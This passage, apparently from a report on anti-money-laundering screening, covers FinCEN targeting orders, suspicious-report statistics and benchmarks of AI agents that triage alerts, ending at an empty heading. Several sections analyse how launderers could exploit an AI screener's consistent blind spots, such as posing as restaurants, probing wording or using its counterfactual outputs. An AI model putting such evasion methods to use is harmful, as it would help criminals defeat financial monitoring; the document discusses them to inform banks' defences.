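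FinCEN published an order anyway in March 2025, covering money services businesses, such as shops that cash cheques and send money abroad, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. From 14 April, they had to report cash transactions of more than $200. FinCEN chose this figure to include nearly all the transactions that drug cartels might split, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). One business in that case expected its monthly reports to rise from 10 to 3,288. At FinCEN's estimate of about 24 minutes a report, that would take around 1,300 hours a month, the work of roughly eight full-time employees.

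Ordinary customers reacted within days. Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. During the week the order applied to it, the shop lost 50 to 60% of the in-store customers to whom its owner explained the new rules. Some told her they would go to shops outside the area, and a similar business was a five-minute drive away. The shop was suing to stop the order, so its figures may be too high, but the Ninth Circuit noted similar losses elsewhere.

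A launderer could have made the same five-minute drive as easily as the customers did, but the customers' reaction doesn't show what launderers did. The Texas court found that FinCEN had not considered how cartels might respond. The judge also doubted that any cartel would launder millions of dollars $200 at a time.

In September 2025, FinCEN (2025) raised the threshold to $1,000, partly to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, and extended the order to whole counties in Arizona and Texas. People usually have to travel further to avoid a county than to avoid a ZIP code. The current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs until March 2027 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. It exempts businesses that have won court protection. FinCEN encourages businesses to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions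 arranged to avoid the $1,000 threshold, so it hopes to use avoidance as evidence here too.

The threshold changes could help show whether people were avoiding the reports. If they were, transactions just below $200 should have become more common in the covered areas after April 2025, and larger ones should have moved to neighbouring areas. The new cash reports aren't enough to test this, because businesses in the covered areas did not have to report such small sums before the order, and those outside still don't. The requirement to report sums between $200 and $1,000 also ended when the threshold rose to $1,000. A researcher would need the businesses' own records from both sides of the boundary.

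### From fixed rules to agents

An AI agent that reviews alerts depends on the rules that raise them. Even a perfect agent at TD Bank would have received no automated alert about the jewellery companies' cash deposits. A bank that buys an agent only to clear alerts faster still has the same gaps in what its rules flag.

TD Bank's history also suggests that, without outside pressure, banks will probably correct an agent's false alarms much faster than its failures to detect crime. TD's managers readily approved changes that reduced false alarms, because the savings were obvious. They put off changes that might have found more crime, because those meant more alerts and more staff. A bank with an agent faces the same incentive, since closing more alerts cuts costs immediately, while missed cases may not come to light for years.

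The comparison is less reliable when a case depends on context. In 2020, according to FinCEN, a supposed clothing company linked to Sze handled between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, during a pandemic that hurt many cash businesses. TD Bank's rules applied the same dollar thresholds to every business account, from a one-person firm to a Fortune 500 company. An agent that compared the deposits with the customer's stated trade could easily flag the mismatch. But a TD Bank analyst had already highlighted this customer in a report to the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering compliance, whose only comment was to ask for the report less often.

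Agents are also much quicker to change. A bank can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon, although testing the new version takes longer. TD Bank expected to finish upgrading its monitoring software by October 2017 but took until December 2019, and it froze changes to its rules during the work. It froze them again when it decided to replace the system. But technology caused only part of the delay. Employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH transfers in 2012, and a manager rejected the proposal.

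Those employees could identify the gap. When a bank switches off a rule, an auditor can find the change on a list, but an agent's tendency to close alerts about restaurants may not be written down anywhere. The agent also has no published threshold where investigators could look for signs of avoidance. TD Bank's managers knew about many of their gaps and left them open, whereas a bank with an agent could be willing to fix a blind spot but not know it exists.

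## What do money laundering statistics say about screening?

A bank may not know that its agent has a blind spot, and public statistics are too crude to reveal one, even though we might expect convictions and confiscations to fall if launderers had learned to get past the screening. Banks file millions of SARs, police investigate some of them, and courts convict launderers and confiscate money, and the figures for these stages do give some indication of how useful the banks' reports are.

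### From reports to confiscated money

Europol, the EU's police agency, counted nearly a million reports of suspicious transactions for 2014 in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017). Authorities investigated about 10% of the reports further and confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds. In 2023 Europol still estimated that less than 2% of proceeds were confiscated, according to Mondaq's *Europol's first financial and economic crime threat assessment*.

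Britain publishes more detail. The first row below comes from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* and the others from the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), a progress report:

| Stage | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 866,616 | Year to March 2025 |
| Money laundering convictions, England and Wales | 3,756 | 2024 |
| Convictions that a report is known to have assisted | At least 73 | Year to March 2023 |
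| Criminal assets recovered | £243.3m | Year to March 2024 |
| Money laundered through the UK | Perhaps £100bn | Each year |

The figure of 73 is too low. Home Office analysts took it from a database in which police tick a box if a report helped them to recover assets. Investigators often don't know that a report helped, because the information reaches them without its source, and after a few years people forget. Even so, the same database links reports to £230.4 million of frozen or seized assets, 36% of that year's total.

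The estimate of laundering is much less certain, so the share recovered depends mostly on which estimate we divide by. If the total is £100 billion a year, Britain recovers about 0.24% of it. The Home Office also says the total could be in the hundreds of billions, and at £300 billion the share would be 0.08%. The same recoveries would be 2% of the £12 billion of criminal cash that Britain is thought to generate each year.

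The American numbers are bigger but no easier to interpret. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The main suspect appeared in at least one of these filings in 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing.

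The higher figure would be large even if the reports were useless, because anyone who regularly handles more than $10,000 in cash will appear in the database. It would also include suspects whose filings came after the police were already interested in them, as with TD Bank's jewellery companies. The 11.7% is a better measure of how often reports give investigators a new lead.

According to FBI figures, about 20,000 of the year's SARs (0.4%) concerned people the bureau was investigating, counting only the five types of investigation that FinCEN lists. This is a rough measure of the reports' usefulness, because other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the database, 86% had used it to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low, and satisfied users may have been more willing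 to answer.

What happens to a report also depends heavily on who receives it. In most countries, reports first go to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that analyses them and passes some on to the police. The Egmont Group is the international network of these units. Its *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviewed official evaluations of 23 jurisdictions in and around Europe and found that police in those with lower ratings tended to underuse what the units sent them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) likewise finds that police still have some trouble obtaining and processing financial information. A low conviction rate may therefore reflect a shortage of detectives, even if banks screen well.

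### Do more reports bring more convictions?

When records don't link reports to convictions, researchers can still check whether countries with more reports also convict more launderers. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) made this comparison for 28 EU countries in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, using Europol's counts of reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Conviction figures were missing for five countries, including France.

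They assumed that reports and convictions, both per 100,000 people, follow the relation

convictions = A × reports^β

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, whose slope is β:

log(convictions) = log(A) + β × log(reports)

If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If β is 0, convictions don't change with reports. If β is between 0 and 1, convictions rise with reports, but each extra report adds fewer than the last.

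Because cases take time, the researchers compared each year's reports with convictions over the following years. These are their results for average convictions over the next three years, with β converted into the effect of doubling the reports:

| Comparison | β | Convictions when reports double |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years together | 0.48 | 39% more |
| Each country with itself | 0.76 | 69% more |
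| Each country with itself, allowing for a time trend | 0.18 | 13% more |
| The same, also allowing for population, police numbers and the shadow economy | −0.01 | No real change |

The first two results are statistically significant and the last two are not. The first result implies that a country would need more than four times as many reports to double its convictions.

The second row uses country fixed effects, which give each country its own value of A. This matters because countries count such different things. Jensen and colleagues estimate that Spain's A is about 2,000 times Ireland's, a gap too large for better detective work to explain. They suspect that Spain handles or counts these cases differently. Such a difference doesn't affect the results if it stays the same over time, because fixed effects compare Spain only with itself in other years.

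Fixed effects for countries can't deal with changes that happen everywhere at once. Here are two invented countries:

| | Reports, 2006 | Reports, 2014 | Convictions, 2006 | Convictions, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Country B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 80 |

Reports and convictions rose together in each country, so comparing each country with itself over time shows a link. But reports grew twice as much in country B as in country A, while convictions doubled in both, so B's extra reports added nothing to the growth in convictions. Allowing for time means checking whether convictions grew faster where reports grew faster.

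In the real data, increased reporting of suspected money laundering had no detectable effect on convictions. Reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014, and convictions rose too, but Jensen and colleagues suggest that political pressure drove both increases by making banks report more and prosecutors take laundering more seriously.

### What the null result leaves open

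The estimate is imprecise. Controlling only for a time trend, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% fewer convictions to about 41% more when reports double. That range includes a 30% rise, which a government might think well worth having. Errors in the counts also push the estimate towards zero, and the researchers found that even a single intelligence unit's annual reports could contradict one another.

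Allowing for time can also hide a real benefit. If extra reports did cause extra convictions, but every country increased its reports at about the same rate, the benefit would look like a common trend, and the method would remove it along with the effects of political pressure. Only the differences between countries' growth rates can count as evidence.

The study also counts convictions regardless of their size, so convicting someone like Da Ying Sze, who moved $474 million through TD Bank, counts the same as convicting a student who lent out a bank account. An employee of Denmark's intelligence unit pointed out to the researchers that reports also help convict people of other crimes, such as tax evasion, and the data leave those convictions out. Finding that *more* reports don't help wouldn't mean that a country could do without them, since the first thousand might be invaluable even if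 the next hundred thousand were nearly worthless.

That last possibility is quite plausible, because banks have good reasons to file reports that they don't expect anyone to need.

### Crying wolf

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006; journal version 2011) models these reasons. In the model, banks monitor transactions and send reports to the government, which uses them to decide whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report laundering pays a fine. If the fine is too high, the bank also reports transactions it finds only slightly suspicious, and its reports become less informative.

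A simplified version shows how this works. Say a report costs the bank c, and a missed launderer costs it F in fines on average. If the bank thinks there is a chance p that a customer is laundering money, filing is worthwhile when

p × F > c, or equivalently p > c / F

If a report costs the bank $100 and the expected fine for failing to report a launderer is $10,000, the bank reports anyone who seems more than 1% likely to be one. If the expected fine rises to $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

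Now suppose the bank has three groups of suspicious customers:

| Chance that a customer is a launderer | Customers | Launderers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |

With the lower fine, the bank reports the first two groups, and one report in 28 is about a launderer. With the higher fine, it reports all three, and one report in 185 is about a launderer. The police now have reports on 600 launderers instead of 400. But if they have time to investigate only 1,000 reports, picked at random, they'll find about five launderers instead of 36.

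The damage occurs because the police can't tell strong reports from weak ones. If they could recognise the first group, they would investigate those 1,000 people and find 200 launderers under either fine. Weak reports also do less harm in a database that investigators search by name, which is how American agencies mostly seem to use theirs. A report that nobody would otherwise have read may help a detective who already has a suspect.

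Some evidence suggests that banks report too many harmless transactions, but it isn't conclusive. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which American reports rose while laundering convictions fell, and the opposite happened in the Netherlands, though other differences between the two countries could explain this. In Britain, a business that suspects a transaction can ask the authorities for consent to proceed. When the government raised the threshold for these requests from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023, requests fell but the value of assets denied to suspects didn't change much, according to the Home Office. This suggests that the requests about small sums had achieved little.

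*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that Italian bankers probably file too many weak reports of suspicious transactions. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reporting before and after official inspections and found that inspected banks went on to file more reports, and not only poor ones. Both findings can be right, because banks may file too many weak reports in general while an inspection makes a careless bank report some launderers it had been ignoring.

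### When a report costs almost nothing

In the simplified model, only the ratio of the cost of a report, c, to the fine, F, matters. If an AI agent cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank's reporting threshold drops from 1% to 0.1%, just as it would if the fine had gone up tenfold. The number of reports could therefore surge even if regulators changed nothing.

In *More SARs, not better ones*, Butler (2026) predicts this increase in suspicious activity reports (SARs) over the next two to four years. Her article for the Thomson Reuters Institute quotes Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, as saying that "nobody ever has" got into trouble for filing too many reports. He doubts that anyone will. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens with an agent's help.

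The change could also come suddenly, because a few banks file so many of the reports. The largest American institutions each file more than 500 SARs a day, while an average community bank files about 50 a year. If one of the largest banks adjusted its agent and filed 10% more, it would add about 18,000 reports a year, as many as 365 community banks file. A jump in the national figure might therefore reflect one bank's new settings rather than any change in crime.

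Cheap agents could instead improve reports if banks use them to investigate more thoroughly. If an agent could show that 9,000 of the 10,000 customers in the middle group were innocent, the bank would need to report only 2,000 people from the first two groups, and one in five would be a launderer. Whether reports improve therefore depends on whether investigating or writing reports becomes cheaper. An agent does both, but the bank gains less from investigating if nobody penalises it for filing a weak report.

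The quality of a report's writing may also become less informative, because an agent can write three careful pages about every restaurant in town. When a person had to write each report, the police could infer from that much care that someone at the bank had thought the case worth an afternoon's work.

A launderer is about as safe when a report goes unread as when the bank closes the alert. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a large volume of reports may even help launderers to "hide among the masses". If a bank reported everyone in its agent's blind spot as a precaution, launderers could therefore still exploit the blind spot almost as well as before.

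### Is the whole system a failure?

Pol (2020) gives the harshest assessment, calling anti-money laundering "the world's least effective policy experiment". In Jensen and colleagues' summary, he argues that authorities seize less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds and that the system costs far more than it recovers. He partly blames the habit of measuring activity, such as the number of reports, rather than the outcomes that matter, such as convictions or a fall in crime.

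One reply is that the system's main benefit is deterrence, which convictions don't measure. In the inspection game, a bank that inspects slightly more than 25% of cases deters every offender, so it catches nobody. A bank that never inspects also catches nobody, so we can't tell from convictions alone which bank deters crime.

Jensen and colleagues doubt the deterrent effect. They argue that launderers fear frozen assets and prison, so a secret report deters them only if it leads to one of these. If more reports don't produce more convictions, the case for a deterrent effect is weaker. Their argument about the number of reports is fair, but offenders also meet parts of the system that aren't secret, such as identity checks, awkward questions and closed accounts. These can drive launderers away, though perhaps only to another bank, as seems to have happened with the Colombian withdrawals at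 TD Bank.

Screening may also reduce crime by making laundering expensive. If a drug dealer has to pay a launderer 15% of his takings instead of 5%, drug dealing becomes less profitable, even if the authorities recover nothing. The 0.1% is therefore a poor measure of everything the system achieves. Pol's other complaint still applies, because nobody has shown that the benefit is worth the cost. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) found that official evaluations mostly rely on argument and judgement because reliable data don't exist.

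The fees that launderers charge might be a better measure of how well screening works than convictions are. Fees should rise when screening gets harder to beat and fall when someone finds a reliable way past it. But the police mostly learn about fees from the launderers they catch, who may not be typical.

### Why a blind spot wouldn't show

An exploited agent would barely affect any of these statistics, as the imaginary bank from the first section shows. When half of the bank's launderers started posing as restaurants, the number of launderers' cases that the agent wrongly closed rose from 45 a month to about 470. If the bank would otherwise have reported all of them, it now files about 5,100 fewer reports a year. That is 0.1% of the American total, which has recently been growing by about 100,000 a year. If one report in 1,000 leads to a conviction, there will be about five fewer convictions,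 some years from now.

The bank's own records are more detailed, but most of them show only what an analyst decided, not whether a crime had occurred. Suppose 100 launderers passed through the bank last year and analysts recognised 60 of them. The files list the other 40 as innocent, so an agent trained on them learns to close cases like those 40. If the bank then tests agents against the analysts' decisions, one that copies every mistake gets a perfect score, while one that catches those 60 launderers and 20 more is marked wrong on the extra 20. Benchmarks that score agents against analysts have the same problem.

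Better labels would have to come from outside the bank, and they seldom do. A bank that files a report may never hear whether the police found it useful. Butler notes that American banks have filed special reports on marijuana businesses since 2014 without any clear public account of whether these helped the police. According to the European Commission, new EU rules require the authorities that receive financial intelligence to give feedback to the intelligence unit. This feedback will improve a bank's screening only if the unit passes on something specific enough for the bank to use.

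Even perfect feedback would cover only the cases that the bank reported. If the agent closes a launderer's alert, the police get no report to comment on. They may catch him later for something else, but the launderers they catch are likely to be the less careful ones. A bank that learned only from them would get better at stopping careless launderers but learn little about how careful ones avoid detection.

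Fraud is easier to measure than laundering because it has victims who can be surveyed. The Home Office reports that a survey of households in England and Wales estimated 4.16 million frauds in the year to March 2025, while the national reporting system recorded 1.23 million. The two figures cover somewhat different crimes, but comparing them gives some idea of how much fraud goes unrecorded. Laundering has no comparable victims to survey. When the Home Office asked businesses about it, 2% said they had known of or suspected incidents in the past year, but a business that had been completely fooled would have answered no.

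To find out what it misses, a screener has to examine some of the cases that nobody thought worth examining. Some British supervisors reviewed a random selection of 681 businesses that they had rated as medium or low risk. They found that 68 belonged in a higher risk category and that 142 were breaking the rules. A bank could similarly learn about its agent's mistakes by re-reviewing a random sample of the alerts that the agent had closed.

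## How accurate and consistent are AI agents, and do they share mistakes?

Banks rarely publish how often their agents are wrong, so most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of cases with an answer key. These cases don't adapt to the agent, so a score measures how often it is wrong before anyone has tried to exploit it.

### Investigating alerts

Bretton AI, a company that sells AI agents to banks, released L1 AML Bench in December 2026. It tests the first review of an alert. Fourteen models worked on 79 investigations. A model passed only if it made the right decision about escalation and also produced an accurate record that a bank could defend. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, gives the five best results:

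| Model | Developer | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33% |

The best model therefore passed about 34 of the 79 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, so these five models might rank differently on another set of cases. Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, might do better, but they are missing from the top five, presumably because Bretton AI didn't test them.

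Across all 14 models, decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also had a good enough record. So even when a model made the right decision, its record failed more than half the time. That would matter to an examiner, but the 65% matters more to a launderer, who only cares whether the agent closes his alert. But like any overall accuracy figure, the 65% could overstate how well a model judges alerts if it simply gave the more common answer.

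Eight of the 14 models failed to escalate cases that needed it more often than they raised false alarms, an error that helps launderers. For 11 of the 14, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than wrong data. These models often found the warning signs but still reached the wrong conclusion, so connecting them to more of the bank's systems won't necessarily help.

The average pass rate fell to 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties. A launderer can add counterparties by sending money through more accounts, although each extra account costs something and gives the bank another chance to notice him. The other 87% includes failures of record-keeping, so the models did not necessarily close all of those cases.

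Randall points out that Bretton AI sells services of this kind to banks. Low scores for models on their own make its product look more necessary. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the statement that First National Bank of Omaha's agents identify 100% of the cases needing further review. The bank's agents do narrower jobs with tools built for them, which could explain part of the difference. The bank also assesses its own results.

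### What the model has to work with

A model can do much better or worse depending on the evidence it receives and the checks on its answer. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed a triage system around this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Software collects a bundle of evidence about the alert, including the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases. Each item has its own number.
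2. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite numbered items for its claims and list any evidence that is missing or points the other way.
3. A checker confirms that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If they don't, the model has to try again.
4. The system changes or removes a fact that the model called important and runs the case again, which is known as a counterfactual check. If the model escalated an alert because of a risky counterparty, removing that counterparty should affect the decision. If nothing changes, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

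The researchers' main test data were 20,000 synthetic alerts, which came from a statistical model of a real bank's confidential records. They measured precision, the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious, and recall, the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect system and drops sharply if either part is low.

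| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thresholds | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Machine learning on the network of payments | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model with evidence bundle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The evidence bundle brought most of the improvement. Without it, 38% of the model's citations pointed to items that didn't exist. The full system missed one suspicious alert in four, slightly more than the simple thresholds did, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used. The test also used synthetic launderers, who may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

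For 58% of alerts, the full system could also find a small, plausible change to the facts that would have changed the outcome. This is meant to show investigators what would settle a doubtful case. But a launderer could use a list of small changes that turn "escalate" into "dismiss" to disguise a case. A bank that uses this kind of check should probably guard its output as carefully as the agent's instructions.

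### Following stolen cryptocurrency

Once investigators know about a crime, they can ask an agent to trace the money. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. The agent starts with a few known transfers and searches public records on the Ethereum network, choosing which accounts to examine and when to stop. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case.

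The agent used GPT-6 Astra, with one run per case and at most 50 rounds of searching. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 60% of those it should have found. The averages cover some very different results:

| Case | Relevant transfers | Share retrieved in searches | Share submitted | Share of submission that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
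| ATO | 51 | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 0.5% | 17% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 85% |

The 60% average gives a case with 45 transfers as much weight as one with 431,719. Across all cases, the agent found about 12,000 of 692,000 transfers, or less than 2%. In the three largest cases, it stopped searching long before it had followed all the branches. The limit of 50 rounds may explain some of this, and raising it might help. But every bank has to limit how long an agent works on a case, and an offender might split money into more branches than the agent can follow within any practical limit.

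In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved every relevant transfer but submitted only one of them, along with five wrong ones. Some omissions in other cases are more excusable. In the Lendf.Me case, for example, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had an amount of zero.

Fu and colleagues also ran four OpenAI models three times each on Bybit. For each model, at least 87% of the transfers it submitted were correct. But GPT-6 Astra submitted about half of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the other three submitted less than 5% of theirs. A bank that checked only whether the submitted transfers were correct would have judged the four models about equally good.

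### Does an agent repeat its decisions?

Bretton AI promises "consistent and defensible outcomes" on its product page, *AI agents for financial crime compliance*. People who worry that agents are predictable also assume that agents are consistent. Several groups have tested this assumption by running agents repeatedly on identical inputs.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 526 tasks, in some of which the agent should act while in others it should hold back. The researchers ran two models three times on every task and counted how often the result changed between a pass and a fail:

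| Model | What the agent should do | Result changed across three runs | Chance that a second run reverses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Act | 9.6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hold back | 16.2% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Act | 23.2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Hold back | 37.3% | 25% |

The last column follows from the one before it. If three results aren't all the same, two agree and one differs, so two of the three runs chosen at random will disagree two times in three.

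Kimi K2.5's results changed between runs on more than a third of the tasks where it should have held back, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. An agent's overall score can hide this inconsistency. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6%, 53.5% and 55.1% in the three runs, so it would have seemed quite stable to someone who compared only these totals.

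*KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a test published by the software company Taktile, is closer to bank work. Agents searched for bad news about 47 real businesses and decided which of nine categories, such as fraud or sanctions, applied to each. The researchers ran three agents three times each on all 47 businesses. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent verdicts 83.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

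In one case, all three runs found the same settled lawsuit against an oilfield company in Kansas. One run flagged the company and the other two cleared it. The agent had the same facts each time but didn't always rate them as serious enough to flag.

Ahn and colleagues say that more capable models are also more consistent. Their figures don't clearly support this, because GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest accuracy on their leaderboard but the lowest consistency of the three. However, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent.

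Agents vary even more in how they reach a decision. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents answering the same question ten times used between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of steps on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of outcomes and of steps separately. An auditor needs to understand how an agent reached its decision, which may be hard if the steps change each time, but a launderer can ignore the steps as long as the agent keeps closing alerts about him.

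### Changing the instructions

Small changes in wording can matter as much as changing the model. In *KYBench*, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three versions of the same instruction:

| Instruction, followed by the business's name | F1 |
|---|---|
| Identify regulatory and financial crime risks for | 87.1% |
| Screen for compliance concerns about | 82.0% |
| Research adverse media for | 77.1% |

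These scores use a version of F1 that gives the agent credit for real problems the human annotators missed. Some of the ten-point spread could be chance, since there were only 47 businesses and the agents can give different results from one run to the next. But asking the agent to plan its investigation before starting raised its score by a similar amount, 9.8 points.

The bank writes these instructions, but an offender can choose the words in his own file, such as the description of a payment or the name of a company. The experiment didn't test whether agents are as sensitive to those words as they are to the instructions. If they are, an offender could try several descriptions until one worked, as some of Chile's fish vendors did when they called their hake "frozen".

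### People disagree too

An agent that reverses itself on one case in six should be compared with the analysts it replaces. Ahn and colleagues consider this 83% consistency about as good as the agreement between two senior analysts working independently. Their human annotators disagreed about the same businesses that divided the agents, which suggests that many of those cases are borderline. However, the paper doesn't give a measured rate of disagreement between people, so the comparison is an informed guess.

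If the guess is right and also applies to bank alerts, a second human analyst would match the first about 83% of the time. The models' 65% on L1 AML Bench would then be about 18 points short of the human rate, rather than 35 points short of 100%.

Even if each analyst is as consistent as an AI agent, an offender may find a team of analysts harder to exploit. Suppose half of a bank's analysts always close alerts about restaurants and the other half always escalate them. A launderer who owns a restaurant can't choose who gets his file, so each alert has a 50% chance of being escalated. If the bank gives all its alerts to one agent that always closes those about restaurants, he can rely on his being closed. The bank may see the change as an improvement, because every customer now gets the same treatment.

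### Which errors can an offender use?

Suppose launderers are evenly divided among five types of front business: restaurants, car washes, jewellers, nail salons and travel agencies. One agent misses a random 20% of the launderers in each group. A second agent misses all those using restaurants and catches the rest. Both miss 20% overall, so a benchmark would give them the same score.

The first agent has a 20% chance of missing each alert, whatever cover a launderer chooses. If his account raises five alerts, the chance that the agent misses all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The second agent misses every alert about a restaurant, so a launderer who uses one as cover can raise any number of alerts without being caught. The average miss rate therefore measures how well a bank's agent does against offenders who haven't studied it. For offenders who have, the bank should look at the highest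 miss rate among the disguises they can afford.

Real agents make both kinds of error. *AgentAbstain* reports three runs of GPT-5.5 on each task where it should have acted. The model passed all three runs on 211 tasks, only some on 25, and none on 22. Of its 102 failed runs, 66 were on tasks it never passed, so by this rough measure about two thirds of its errors were systematic.

Three runs can't prove that an agent will always fail, so the true share may be lower. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* describes agents that keep giving the same wrong answer. It found that consistent answers were generally more likely to be correct, though on easy tasks the gap ranged from nothing for Claude to 16.5 points for Gemini. A bank can therefore treat disagreement between runs as a warning sign, but this won't catch the errors most useful to an offender, which the agent makes every time.

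Random variation at these levels would slow an offender's learning only a little. In the earlier example, the offender needed at least seven answers to find the cut-off. If every answer varied as much as the results in *AgentAbstain*, that minimum would rise to between nine and 17. Answers probably vary most close to the cut-off, so variation matters even less to an offender who stays well on the safe side of it.

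The premise that agents are consistent is therefore only partly true. They often change their decisions on doubtful cases but are much more consistent on the rest, including some they reliably get wrong. Offenders have little use for the doubtful cases, so how often an agent changes its decisions overall is a poor guide to how easily they can exploit it.

### Different models, same mistakes

L1 AML Bench hints that a reliable error an offender finds in one agent may also work on others. All 14 models failed the same 24 of its 79 cases. If the models had failed independently, each with the average pass rate of 28%, the chance that all 14 would fail a given case would be 0.72¹⁴, or about 1%, so we would expect fewer than one such case.

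Some cases are harder than others, which explains part of the difference. But even if all 79 had been as hard as those with ten or more counterparties, independent failures would have produced only about 11 cases that every model failed. So the models seem to have trouble with the same things, and not just because some files are long.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a much larger scale. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

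Models from the same company agreed more often, as did those with the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has continued, today's better models may share more of their errors than those did.

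The link between accuracy and shared mistakes may have a fairly innocent explanation. Good models answer the easy questions correctly, so their mistakes are on difficult ones, which may each have one especially plausible wrong answer. Whatever the reason, if the same disguise fools every good model, an offender can use it everywhere.

Some of the 24 shared failures may not be errors, because the models had to match analysts' decisions, and analysts can be wrong too.

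Studies of forecasting have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But suppose two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, and it doesn't happen. Both are off by 0.7 in the same direction, though neither made a mistake. Correlations between forecasting errors therefore overstate how much faulty reasoning the models share.

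Copies of the same model are the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors of agents based on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of n with correlation ρ is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), which is equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The correlation may be inflated for the reason just given, but a bank that runs the same model ten times still gets far fewer than ten independent judgments.

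Using a different model as the checker doesn't fully solve this. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that the markers overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. This is a reason to doubt another result from *KYBench*, in which a language model rated the agents' investigations at 14.6 out of 20 and the human analysts' at 13.5. The model wasn't told which reports came from people and could search the web to check them, but it may still have scored reports higher when their reasoning resembled its own.

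### When everyone uses the same screener

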